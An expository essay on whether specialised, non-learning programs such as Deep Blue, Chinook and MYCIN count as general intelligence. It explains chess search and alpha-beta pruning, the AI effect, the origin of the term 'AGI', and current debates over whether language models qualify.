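# Specialised programs that outperform humans without learning, and whether they count as general intelligence

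## How programs that do not learn came to beat people at single tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, which people usually measure against human abilities. There is no agreed definition, and much of the disagreement is about which machines should count. Computers have outperformed people at arithmetic since the mid-twentieth century, at checkers since the 1990s and at chess since 1997, yet almost nobody calls these machines generally intelligent. Some of the same people do apply the term to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, although these are worse than the older programs at many of the tasks those programs perform. Whether that is consistent depends on why the older programs didn't count as generally intelligent.

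A non-learning program is one whose programmers wrote out its behaviour. They fitted nothing to data, and the program does not change with experience. A pocket calculator, for example, always multiplies by the steps its designers fixed. A specialised program, commonly called narrow AI, is built for a single task or a small fixed set of tasks, whether or not it learned. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Its developers adjust those values until the network predicts text well, then train it further to follow instructions.

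*Thinking Machines*, a history of AI in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, uses Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess computer, as its example of narrow AI. It describes AGI as a program that could learn to complete any task, which requires both breadth and learning. The article also quotes the computer scientist Ben Goertzel, who set only one condition for general intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments", and left open how the machine acquired the ability. A program that never learned could in principle meet Goertzel's condition but not the magazine's.

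### How a chess program chooses a move

Machines played chess by fixed procedure before there were electronic computers. In Communications of the ACM, the historian of technology Herbert Bruderer describes an electromechanical machine that the Spaniard Leonardo Torres Quevedo developed from 1912. Its levers, gears and relays carried out a six-part procedure that could checkmate a human opponent's king with a king and a rook. One person can work out in advance what to do in every case of this ending, but a whole game of chess has far too many cases for that. According to a Computer History Museum essay on games and AI, a player has up to 38 legal moves at each turn, and a typical game lasts about 42 moves by each side. With 38 choices at each of 84 turns, there would be 38⁸⁴ possible games, a number with 133 digits.

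Programmers therefore had the machine look a limited distance ahead. From the current position the program generates every legal move, then every reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, until it reaches a set depth. The result is a branching structure, the game tree, and each single move by one player adds one level to it, which programmers call a ply. Few branches reach checkmate within the limit, so the program needs another way to tell good final positions from bad ones. The programmers supply it as a hand-written score, the evaluation function, which in its simplest form is a weighted sum:

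score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one feature of the position, such as how many more rooks one side has than the other, or how exposed a king is. Each w is the weight given to that feature. With the textbook weights of 5 for a rook and 1 for a pawn, a side that is a rook ahead and two pawns behind scores +3.

The program then works backwards from these scores. On its own turns, it takes the highest score it can reach, and on the opponent's turns, it assumes the lowest. This rule is called minimax. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who set out the structure of a chess program in 1950, was among the first to apply it to computer chess.

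Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and looks only as far as the opponent's reply. Move A allows two replies, which lead to positions worth 3 and 5. The opponent will pick the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. The first reply the program examines for B leads to a position worth 2. The opponent could choose that reply, so B is worth at most 2. Since A guarantees 3, the program plays A without examining B's other reply. That reply leads to a position worth 9, but no value there could have changed the decision.

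This shortcut is alpha-beta pruning. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) describes the lines it removes as provably irrelevant, so a program with pruning finds a move of the same value as a program without it, only sooner. That makes it safer than a heuristic, a rule of thumb that works most of the time, although the museum's essay classes it as one. The paper also states that a search d plies deep with b moves in each position covers roughly b^d positions, while alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) in the best case. For 38 moves and four plies, that cuts about 2.1 million positions to about 1,400, and the same effort can search up to twice as deep.

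The best case depends on trying good moves first. If the program in the example had started with B, it would have had nothing to compare the 2 with and would have had to examine all four replies. Chess programs therefore search one ply deep, then two, then three, using each result to order the moves for the next search.

This procedure requires no understanding of chess beyond the rules and the score, and for a time programmers doubted that this would be enough. According to the museum, programmers who were also experienced players added a good deal of human knowledge to their early programs, including rules for discarding moves that looked bad. Programs with less knowledge and faster hardware eventually beat theirs. A move that looks bad to most players is occasionally the winning one, and a program that discards it early never finds it. By the 1980s, progress came mostly from machines that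 searched more positions in the same time.

### The record against people

Deep Blue was the end point of that line. A team at Carnegie Mellon University had built its forerunner, Deep Thought, which searched about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of the team moved to IBM. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, they described a system of 30 linked computers, each with 16 purpose-built chess chips, that searched an average of 200 million positions a second. Their plan for the evaluation function, also in the slides, was to put into hardware every evaluation term found in chess books and to add terms against every known weakness of computer players.

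In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match, with two wins, one loss and three draws. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) gives the machine's speed as 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's as two. Deep Blue's designers later gave a lower average of 126 million for the match itself. At either speed, the machine examined tens of millions of positions for each one Kasparov considered, yet it won by only one point. Kasparov therefore cannot have been choosing his moves by a slower version of the same search.

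An observer could easily misread the machine. In the first game, Kasparov found one move so unlike a computer's that he suspected human interference. According to *Distillations*, Murray Campbell, one of the engineers, explained long afterwards that the program had failed to settle on a best move, so a safeguard had picked one at random.

Programmers went further in checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board) than in chess. The first strong checkers program did learn: Arthur Samuel began work on it in the 1950s, and in 1963 it won a single game against a capable player. Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started in 1989, relied on alpha-beta search, a heuristic score and stored endgames. Its chief opponent was Marion Tinsley, who had lost three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley narrowly won their title match in 1992. He withdrew from the rematch in 1994 because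 of illness and died eight months later, so it was never settled which of them was better. Schaeffer and colleagues report that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

The group then tried to settle the doubt about Tinsley by working out the result of perfect play. Working backward from the end of the game, they solved the trivial positions with one piece on the board, then every position with two pieces, each of which leads to a solved position or a repetition, and so on up to ten pieces. This gave them the exact results of 39 trillion positions, which they compressed into a 237-gigabyte database. A second set of programs searched forward from the start of the game until the lines of play reached positions in the database. Players must capture when they can, so pieces leave the board quickly and most lines soon reach such a position. The search used Chinook's heuristic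 scores to choose where to look next, but only proven results counted towards the answer.

A proof announced in 2007 showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play by both sides. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, but the forward search covered only roughly 10¹⁴, about one in five million, because pruning had made the rest irrelevant to the result. Specialists call the proof a weak solution because it supplies a strategy from the opening position but does not evaluate every position that could arise. The program can never lose a game it plays from the start, but if its opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof does not necessarily contain the way to win.

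Being unbeatable is about as far as superiority at a task can go. "Checkers Is Solved" describes the result as "compelling evidence of the power of limited-knowledge approaches to artificial intelligence". This complicates any case for calling the program generally intelligent, because it became unbeatable while depending less and less on anything a checkers player would recognise as knowledge of the game.

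MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford University, took the opposite approach. It was an expert system, in which developers wrote specialists' knowledge as a large collection of if-then rules, separate from the inference engine that applied them to each case. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who led this school, held that a large store of knowledge could make up for simple reasoning. MYCIN's task was to choose drugs for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. For example, if a patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, MYCIN always counted this as evidence for tuberculous meningitis.

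Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared MYCIN with physicians. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all ten prescriptions for every case, without knowing who had written them or that a computer was among the prescribers.

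The judges rated MYCIN's treatment acceptable in 52 of 80 assessments, or 65%. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%. The treatment actually given scored 57.5%, the resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN covered every treatable organism, as did three of the five faculty members.

These figures are better evidence that MYCIN matched specialists than that it beat them. The best faculty member received 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than the program, and the researchers acknowledged that ten cases were few. Their statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed (p < 0.01), but they reported no separate result for MYCIN against the faculty, and the student's low score alone accounts for a good part of the spread. The format also suited the program, because someone else had examined the patient, decided what was worth recording and written the summary.

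### How much learning a "non-learning" program contains

Few of the famous examples strictly meet the definition of a non-learning program. Deep Blue's designers set nearly all the weights in its evaluation function by hand, but they used automatic analysis to help with a few of them, and they let a database of grandmasters' games influence its opening play. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, adds that the team changed the weights for positional features between games of the 1997 match against Kasparov. Deep Blue did not learn from these games itself, but its programmers used what they had learned to adjust it before the next game.

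MYCIN's rules drew on specialists' experience, published case series and data from hundreds of patients' records at three hospitals. People read the records, decided what followed from them and wrote the rules, whereas a trained system would have learned from the data itself. The checkers databases, by contrast, hold 39 trillion results that programs derived entirely from the rules of the game, without using records of games people had played.

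Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain, changed publicly from a program that did not learn to one that did. For years its evaluation function was a sum of chess concepts that experts had written by hand. The developers tested and tuned this function on Fishtest, a system that plays very large numbers of games between versions of the program, and used the results alongside their own judgement to decide which changes and values to keep. Stockfish was already quite different from Deep Blue at this stage, because the exact values of its human-invented terms depended a good deal on data.

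On August 6, 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could do the scoring instead, according to the project's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. They had trained it on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth, so that it learned to estimate the result of a search in one step. They kept the alpha-beta search. In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, which is 63% of the points and a lead of about 93 on the Elo scale of playing strength. At first, users had to switch the network on. Version 12 was the first full release to include it, and the Stockfish team reported that this version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against its predecessor as it lost.

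The hand-written function stayed in the program for three more years, unchanged and used less and less, until the developers deleted it in July 2023. In their note on the change, which a chess blog reposted as *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023), they wrote that the function was probably the best of its class and made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, but had become unimportant for the engine's strength. Version 16.1, which the Chessprogramming wiki dates to February 24, 2024, was the first release that the Stockfish team described as fully neural in its evaluation. Later versions have kept that design. The team writes that version 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and version 19, released in 2026, has a newer network.

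"Non-learning" describes one end of a scale. The calculator and the checkers databases are at that end, MYCIN and Deep Blue are close to it, and the older Stockfish is further away. It is fair to say that Deep Blue did not learn, if this means that people chose what went into it and that playing games changed the program only when they intervened.

In August 2020, Stockfish began using a trained neural network to judge positions. It became much stronger at chess but still did nothing else, and hardly anyone regarded it as more general than before. This suggests that the absence of learning was not the only reason chess programs didn't count as general intelligence.

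### Learning and breadth as separate properties

Two other systems from Google DeepMind are examples of the same pattern on a larger scale. AlphaGo, which defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that had learned from games. AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had already worked out. Both are specialists that learned abilities nobody had managed to write down as rules.

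The table sorts the examples by the two properties.

| | Specialised: one task or a small fixed set | Broad: many different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not learn** | Calculator, Chinook, MYCIN, Deep Blue | Nearly empty |
| **Learned** | Samuel's checkers program, AlphaGo, AlphaFold, Stockfish since 2020 | Language models |

General programs that do not learn were once the main hope of AI research, though almost none exist today. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, believed that search combined with heuristics could solve all the problems of AI, and they named one of their early programs General Problem Solver. The closest programs today are domain-independent solvers, which take a formal description of any problem of a certain kind and solve it, but a person still has to write the description.

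Deep Blue did not learn and could only play chess, so its exclusion from general intelligence does not alone show which of these limits matters. Its creators pointed to its narrowness, saying that if the building were on fire, Kasparov would be smart enough to run out, while the machine would go on sitting there. AlphaFold did learn, and people still call it narrow, so in its case at least the reason must be lack of breadth. A program that handled as wide a range of tasks as a language model, but whose behaviour was written entirely by programmers, would test whether learning matters too. Someone who excludes Deep Blue for its narrowness would have to count this program as generally intelligent, while someone who excludes Deep Blue because it never learned would have to exclude this program as well. Nobody has built such a program, so the two camps can agree about almost every existing machine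 while holding different views of what general intelligence is.

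## Is the exclusion a change of standard after the fact?

Deep Blue was narrow and did not learn, and both are reasonable grounds for excluding it from general intelligence. They would look less reasonable if people had thought of them only after the machine won in 1997. That suspicion is partly justified, because for decades many AI researchers had treated good chess as a sign of intelligence in general, and few people did after the win.

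### What researchers expected of a chess machine

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that one of the reasons for choosing chess as a problem for computers was that people generally thought it required thinking. If a machine played well, they would have to either admit that a machine might think or "further restrict our concept" of thinking. The word "further" suggests that Shannon had seen the concept narrowed before.

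Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon were more definite in 1958, writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, quotes the line but credits it to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase. Simon also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

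Ensmenger's title comes from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who in 1965 had to justify spending expensive computer time on chess. He called the game the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists bred to study heredity. The comparison implied that researchers could learn about more complicated systems by studying a simple one.

Chess suited people in computing for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. Shannon pointed to its exact rules, clear goal and moderate difficulty, but checkers and Go also have exact rules. Ensmenger puts more weight on what chess players had already built: a notation that turned games into data, a large literature of openings and endings, tournaments with agreed procedures and, from the 1960s, the Elo scale, which could measure a program's progress. Chess also had a prestige in the West that Go lacked, and many programmers played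 it. Some employers looked for chess players when hiring programmers. According to Ensmenger, people in computing assumed that mastery of chess was linked to general intelligence.

Researchers argued from that assumption. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field and mocked its chess programs, one of which had recently lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack, a program from MIT, and he lost. An AI newsletter ran a headline announcing that the machine could beat him. Ensmenger points out that the defeat had no bearing on Dreyfus's wider critique, but researchers used it to deflect that critique. Given that they thought a win over a philosopher who never claimed to play well was worth advertising, it is hard to see why beating the world champion in 1997 should have counted for nothing.

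The choice of chess also changed the research. Shannon would have preferred a program that examined only the few promising lines, as strong players do, but the design he described in detail searched every line to a limited depth. That design was robust and easy to write, and in 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program of this kind into 1,024 bytes. By then researchers had almost completely abandoned the selective approach because it rarely won tournaments. Studies of human players indicated that people rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. Computers were getting better at chess by a method that was less and less informative about people, and Ensmenger concludes that the work produced little fundamental theory.

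In the same 1958 paper, Newell, Shaw and Simon insisted that the machine should make good moves for the right reasons, and they valued chess programming as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". Deep Blue did not meet that condition. Anyone who dismissed it in 1997 because it did not think like a person was applying a standard almost forty years old, although most chess programmers had long since dropped it in favour of winning.

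### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it was not thinking. Another writer, Reed, argued that once we know how a machine does something, we no longer regard it as intelligent, whereas a person who beat the world chess champion would seem very bright. Chollet (2019) quotes and disagrees with both in *On the Measure of Intelligence*.

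People had already stopped treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. Davies (2006), in *Happy Deep Blue Day*, recalls that doing a lot of arithmetic was once considered very intelligent behaviour, but says nobody is now surprised that a watch calculates faster than any human. He also reports a joke among AI researchers that the initials stand for "Almost Implemented".

Reactions to Deep Blue fit the pattern closely. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought", and concluded that it didn't. He allowed that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but said that a player could do without deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. Ensmenger presents this as a response to Kasparov's defeat in the 1997 match, but the newspaper article he cites appeared in February 1996, so Hofstadter had revised his view of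 chess more than a year before that defeat.

In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder attributed the dismissal largely to pride. He wrote that commentators had a "face-saving interpretation" ready before the match ended, in which Deep Blue was an idiot savant and the contest no more interesting than one between a pole-vaulter and a helicopter. He also suspected that IBM had a commercial motive for advertising the machine's limits and praising Kasparov's insight and imagination. Having just beaten the human champion, he thought, the company did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

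The other side of the argument also used the analogy with flight. In Humanist's *Deep Blue, human intelligence and AI*, a mailing-list discussion from May 1997, one contributor wrote that refusing to call Deep Blue artificial intelligence because it worked on different principles from people was like refusing to call the Wright brothers' machine artificial flight because it was not much like a bird. Hofstadter and this contributor could agree on every fact about Deep Blue, but they differed on whether thinking is a result, like flying, or one way to get a result, like flapping.

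The charge of changing the standard is strong against anyone who believed before the match that championship chess needed intelligence and decided afterwards that Deep Blue had none. Several commentators avoided this reversal. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, called the machine a "little bit" intelligent and said it knew a tremendous amount about an incredibly narrow area. Van Gelder credited it with a significant measure of intelligence in one formal domain and none in any other. Both could deny that Deep Blue was *generally* intelligent without taking back anything about chess. The AI effect is a complaint about how people use the word "intelligent". It bears on "general" mainly because so many researchers had assumed that a machine able to play chess could do much else.

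John McCarthy, a founder of AI and a pioneer of chess programming, had little reason to belittle computer chess, but he criticised it harshly in *Science* in 1997. He wrote that it had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated from 1910 on breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. In a passage that the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces, he wrote that playing chess requires "certain intellectual mechanisms and not others". He complained that programmers had pursued tournament victories instead of studying those mechanisms. This is a criticism of the research programme, and it would have been just as fair if Deep Blue had lost.

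### What skill at chess is evidence of

François Chollet, a researcher at Google when he wrote his paper, agrees that the field's successes disappointed people. He thinks they were right to be disappointed, because it had been a mistake to infer that a machine that played chess well would be intelligent. A person who plays well must have learned to, and the ability they used to learn chess would have let them learn many other things. Deep Blue's engineers instead worked out how a machine could play and built the answer into it, so its games are evidence of the engineers' intelligence. Chollet argues that people who complain of the AI effect confuse the process of intelligence with the artifact it produces. The mistake is easy to make because the two are intertwined in a human player.

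An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Hardly anyone becomes a chess master without a general ability to learn, so mastery in a person is strong evidence of that ability. But programmers can build a master-level player that lacks it, as Deep Blue's programmers did. Likewise, a child who multiplies six-digit numbers in her head is probably quick at other things, but a pocket calculator is not. This also answers Reed, who would deserve to be thought bright for beating the champion because he would have had to learn how.

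The reply does not excuse the early researchers, who did draw the inference in print. But giving it up when a counterexample appeared was ordinary scientific practice. It would become an evasion only if people also gave up each replacement standard as soon as a machine met it. Chollet at least attached a test to his definition, so others could hold him to it.

Chollet's argument also assumes that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, which not everyone accepts. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, defined AI in 1968 as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. By that definition Deep Blue was a complete success, however it acquired its skill. Someone who holds Minsky's view can agree with Chollet that Deep Blue's chess is no guide to its other abilities and still call the chess intelligent. But they can't treat it as a sign of general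 intelligence, so Chollet's reply about generality holds on either view.

### How "general" entered the name

One reply to the charge is that promoters of the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) adopted it to distinguish what they wanted to build from machines like Deep Blue. On this view, excluding Deep Blue from AGI hardly changes what the term means.

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" reported in this history is Mark Gubrud's, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security for a conference in November 1997, six months after Deep Blue's match against Kasparov. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes his definition. It covers systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in "essentially any phase of industrial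 or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition requires both learning and breadth, and Deep Blue had neither.

AI researchers did not notice Gubrud's paper, and others later coined the term independently. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that the provisional title was "Real AI". He knew this was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". The book appeared in 2005 according to Goertzel and in 2007 according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*. Goertzel had also considered "strong AI", but he wanted to name what existing programs lacked without disparaging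 what they could do. The opposite of "strong AI" is "weak AI", and he thought it needlessly insulting to call existing systems weak when Deep Blue was "a rather strong chess player".

Legg's recollections agree with this. CXOToday's *DeepMind Defines Artificial General Intelligence*, which summarises his 2023 interview with *MIT Technology Review*, reports that the term was meant to distinguish existing AI, such as Deep Blue, from the hypothetical kind. Deep Blue could do one task very well and hardly anything else, whereas human intelligence is very broad. In Google DeepMind's 2025 podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, he cites programs that only played poker or only turned text into speech as typical of the time. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an outsider's account in Scientific American's *In the Race to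 Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She says the term caught on among researchers frustrated by the narrowing of their field, as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue.

The dates weaken this reply, because Gubrud, Goertzel and Legg all used the term after May 1997. A critic could say that the field reached a goal called AI, found it disappointing and moved the standard by giving the remaining ambition a new name. Legg answers that this ambition was the original one. He describes it as "the old dream of AI", a system with very general capability that could learn, reason, write poetry and do mathematics. Rodney Brooks (2018), a roboticist who had no part in coining the term, also writes that human-level performance and intelligence were the clear inspiration when AI began.

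The term's origin also can't show which of Deep Blue's limits matters. Legg's old dream includes both breadth and learning, and he did not choose between them. "I didn't have an especially clear definition", he says in AIPressRoom's *Google DeepMind wants to define what counts as artificial general intelligence*, which reposts part of the *MIT Technology Review* interview. He had been thinking of a field of study, which doesn't need a sharp boundary, rather than a kind of machine.

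### Who had asked for breadth before chess fell

In his *Discourse on the Method* of 1637, 360 years before Deep Blue's victory, René Descartes proposed two ways to tell a person from an automaton built to imitate one. Van Gelder's article on Deep Blue describes both. The first was to hold a conversation, since no machine could arrange its words to answer the sense of whatever people said to it. The second was to try the candidate at many different activities. Descartes thought a machine might do some things very well, but only those its makers had designed it for, whereas people have reason, which he called a "universal instrument". Deep Blue failed both tests, and would have failed them even if chess had never had any prestige.

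The idea of generality was present early in AI, as the name of the General Problem Solver shows, and McCarthy argued for it for much of his career. Chollet cites a later paraphrase of McCarthy's view, that AI should make machines do tasks that "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand". Learning had early advocates too. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine might acquire skills much as a child does. In 1958, the year of Simon's prediction, Friedberg argued that for a machine ever to practise a profession or direct an organisation, people would have to either reduce such work to an exact science or build a machine that could act without exact instructions.

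These requirements were on record long before a machine met the chess standard, but most of the field did not work to them. According to Chollet, the view of intelligence as a collection of programmed skills was so dominant that many AI textbooks did not mention learning at all until the mid-1980s. *Computer Chess*, in Dr. Dobb's, even recommended the game as a general measure of how far AI still was from its objectives. Kasparov's defeat turned an old minority standard into the common one. This is a change that Simon's admirers need to explain, but followers of Descartes held the same standard all along.

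### The same charge on behalf of language models

Some people now make a similar complaint about excluding chatbots. Legg says that some people outside technology ask him whether current systems don't already have human intelligence, since they speak more languages than the questioner and do harder mathematics. In December 2025 he said that the systems showed "a lot more than sparks" of AGI but fell short of it because they were poor at learning new skills over a long period and unreliable at reasoning about images.

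Legg would decide whether a system counts as general intelligence in two stages. The system would first have to match typical human performance on every task in a large collection. A team would then get a month or two to look for any other mental task that people can typically do and the system can't. This standard is demanding but fixed, though a defender of language models might say the second stage moves the goalposts because its purpose is to find new failures. Legg announced that stage in advance and limits it to things an ordinary person can do.

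The older standards are more awkward for people who would exclude language models from general intelligence. Van Gelder wrote in 1997 that machines lacked common sense, that conversation was the classic example of it, and that solving the problem "may well take centuries". Within thirty years, language models were holding conversations on almost any subject. They also handle a far wider range of tasks than any chess program. Someone who excluded Deep Blue on Descartes's two grounds alone would now have to count language models as general intelligence or say what else they lack. They could say language models lack the ability to keep learning, and cite Turing and Friedberg as precedents, but if they never mentioned learning when discussing Deep Blue, it is fair to suspect them of changing the standard.

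Chollet's reply also counts against claims that language models have general intelligence. If a person's skill is good evidence of general ability only because the person had to acquire it in the ordinary way, a language model that passes a school examination has not shown what a pupil shows by passing, because its developers may have trained it on many similar questions. CXOToday's article on the DeepMind definition raises the same doubt about high-school tests, since a pass could reflect either intelligence or rote learning.

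The psychologist Gary Marcus makes the opposite accusation, that enthusiasts have lowered the standard to let chatbots in. In *no virginia agi is not imminent*, he calls it a "huge downgrade" to define AGI as doing better than the average untrained person on many tasks, and holds that no AGI worthy of the name would fail at multi-digit arithmetic. He expects an accurate answer when he presses the square-root button on a calculator, and he wants a general machine to be as reliable. Few people could calculate square roots that reliably. His standard doesn't rule them out, however, because he also asks that the machine recognise and decline what it cannot do, and a person who can't work out a square root can usually say so.

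## General intelligence as breadth of ability

Descartes's second test and Legg's two-stage test both depend on how many different things a machine can do. On the view behind them, a system has general intelligence if it performs well enough at a wide enough range of mental tasks. A calculator doesn't qualify, however fast it multiplies, but a language model that multiplies badly can. How the system acquired its abilities seems not to matter. People who hold this view differ a good deal on how wide the range must be and what counts as a different task.

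### The argument from clear cases

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature*, argues that current language models are generally intelligent. It starts from a common informal definition: a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do (reproduced in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

Chen and colleagues concede that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. Humans clearly have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator does not, "despite superhuman ability at calculations". The remaining question is whether a language model is more like a human or a calculator.

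The commentary uses breadth and depth together to assess general intelligence. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the university, it defines breadth as abilities across several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth is strong performance within those domains. A calculator has great depth in a small part of mathematics and no ability elsewhere, and Deep Blue is similarly limited to chess. A language model is weaker than a calculator at calculation and weaker than Deep Blue at chess, but it performs respectably in every domain listed.

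Chen and colleagues then drop conditions that people don't meet. Nobody is free of error or competent at everything, so a machine need not be either. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people. They sort the evidence they do ask for into three tiers of increasing difficulty. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. They hold that the best language models have reached the first two tiers. In an experiment at the same university in March 2025, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models have general intelligence insofar as individual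 people do.

This argument is better than the one Chollet criticised in the early chess researchers. Those researchers inferred other abilities from a single skill, whereas Chen and colleagues look at many skills. Chen and colleagues still have to infer from tested tasks to untested ones, and they defend this by pointing out that we judge each other in the same way, from conversation and problem-solving. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, replied that we also know other people are human, and so probably produce their answers much as we produce ours. If engineers have worked hard to build something that writes like a person, it is reasonable to want more evidence from it. Maudlin also denies that any output could be enough on its own, because a large enough look-up table could give the same answers without intelligence.

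Another commenter, Daniel Story, found the commentary's standard inconsistent. The commentary defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say that some of those things need a body, it calls this an anthropocentric bias. Story has a point, because if human abilities set the standard, critics may object that some are missing, and if they don't, the commentary needs a different standard.

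They also respond briefly to the objection that children learn a concept from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good a player as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but the faster learner is probably better placed to take up something new, and critics suspect that language models lack this ability.

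### Tasks that nobody planned for

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 were already general intelligence. They contrasted these models with MYCIN, the translation program SYSTRAN and Deep Blue, which "only played chess". They considered the newer models general in five ways. The models covered any topic people had written about online, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, and worked in dozens of languages. Users could also instruct them through in-context learning, in which a model attempts a new task after reading a description or a few worked examples, without any change to its parameters.

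Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers are faster and more reliable.

They consider a system narrow if engineers chose all its tasks beforehand, even if it was trained on many at once, and general if it can do things its designers never envisioned. In-context learning matters so much to them because it extends a system's range from what was in the training data to whatever a user can describe. So although they define general intelligence by breadth, that breadth depends on a form of learning.

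### The Levels of AGI table

The most detailed classification comes from Google DeepMind, where Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, rated systems on two scales. Performance is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality is the range of tasks at which it reaches a given performance. Legg is one of the authors. They revised the paper in September 2025 but kept its assessment of language models from September 2023. The five examples most useful here have these places:

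| System | Generality | Level | Standard for the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator software | Narrow | 0, No AI | None stated |
| SHRDLU | Narrow | 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Deep Blue | Narrow | 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Stockfish | Narrow | 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |
| ChatGPT | General | 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |

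"Levels of AGI" (2023) rates AI systems by performance and separately classes them as narrow or general. It reasonably classes SHRDLU, a program of about 1970, as narrow. SHRDLU discussed a simulated world of toy blocks with its user and moved the blocks on request, but it followed handwritten rules and could talk about nothing else. The paper rates Deep Blue one level below Stockfish, which is also reasonable given how close Deep Blue's match with Kasparov was. Unlike Deep Blue, Stockfish had a trained neural network by 2023, but both are classed as narrow because whether a program learned doesn't affect that classification.

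ChatGPT is the only one of the five in the general column, although it is three levels below Deep Blue. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models competent (at least at the median of skilled adults) at short essays and simple programming, but only emerging at mathematics and at tasks that require factual accuracy. It answers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig by arguing that a model that can do mathematics but isn't reliably correct is not yet general at a sufficient level. Although it classes ChatGPT as general, it says that no public system had reached Level 2, "Competent AGI", which it considers the closest match to many earlier ideas of AGI.

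The calculator's place at Level 0, "No AI", is harder to defend. Morris and colleagues' first principle is that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities and not processes. No person can match a calculator at multiplying long numbers, so on capability alone it belongs beside Stockfish. Level 0 is the only row without a standard of performance, and the paper does not explain what makes a program "No AI". The reason can't just be that a calculator follows a fixed, simple procedure, because SHRDLU also followed rules that its programmer wrote. The most likely explanation is the AI effect, in which people stop seeing a task as a sign of intelligence once machines can do it, as they did with arithmetic long before chess.

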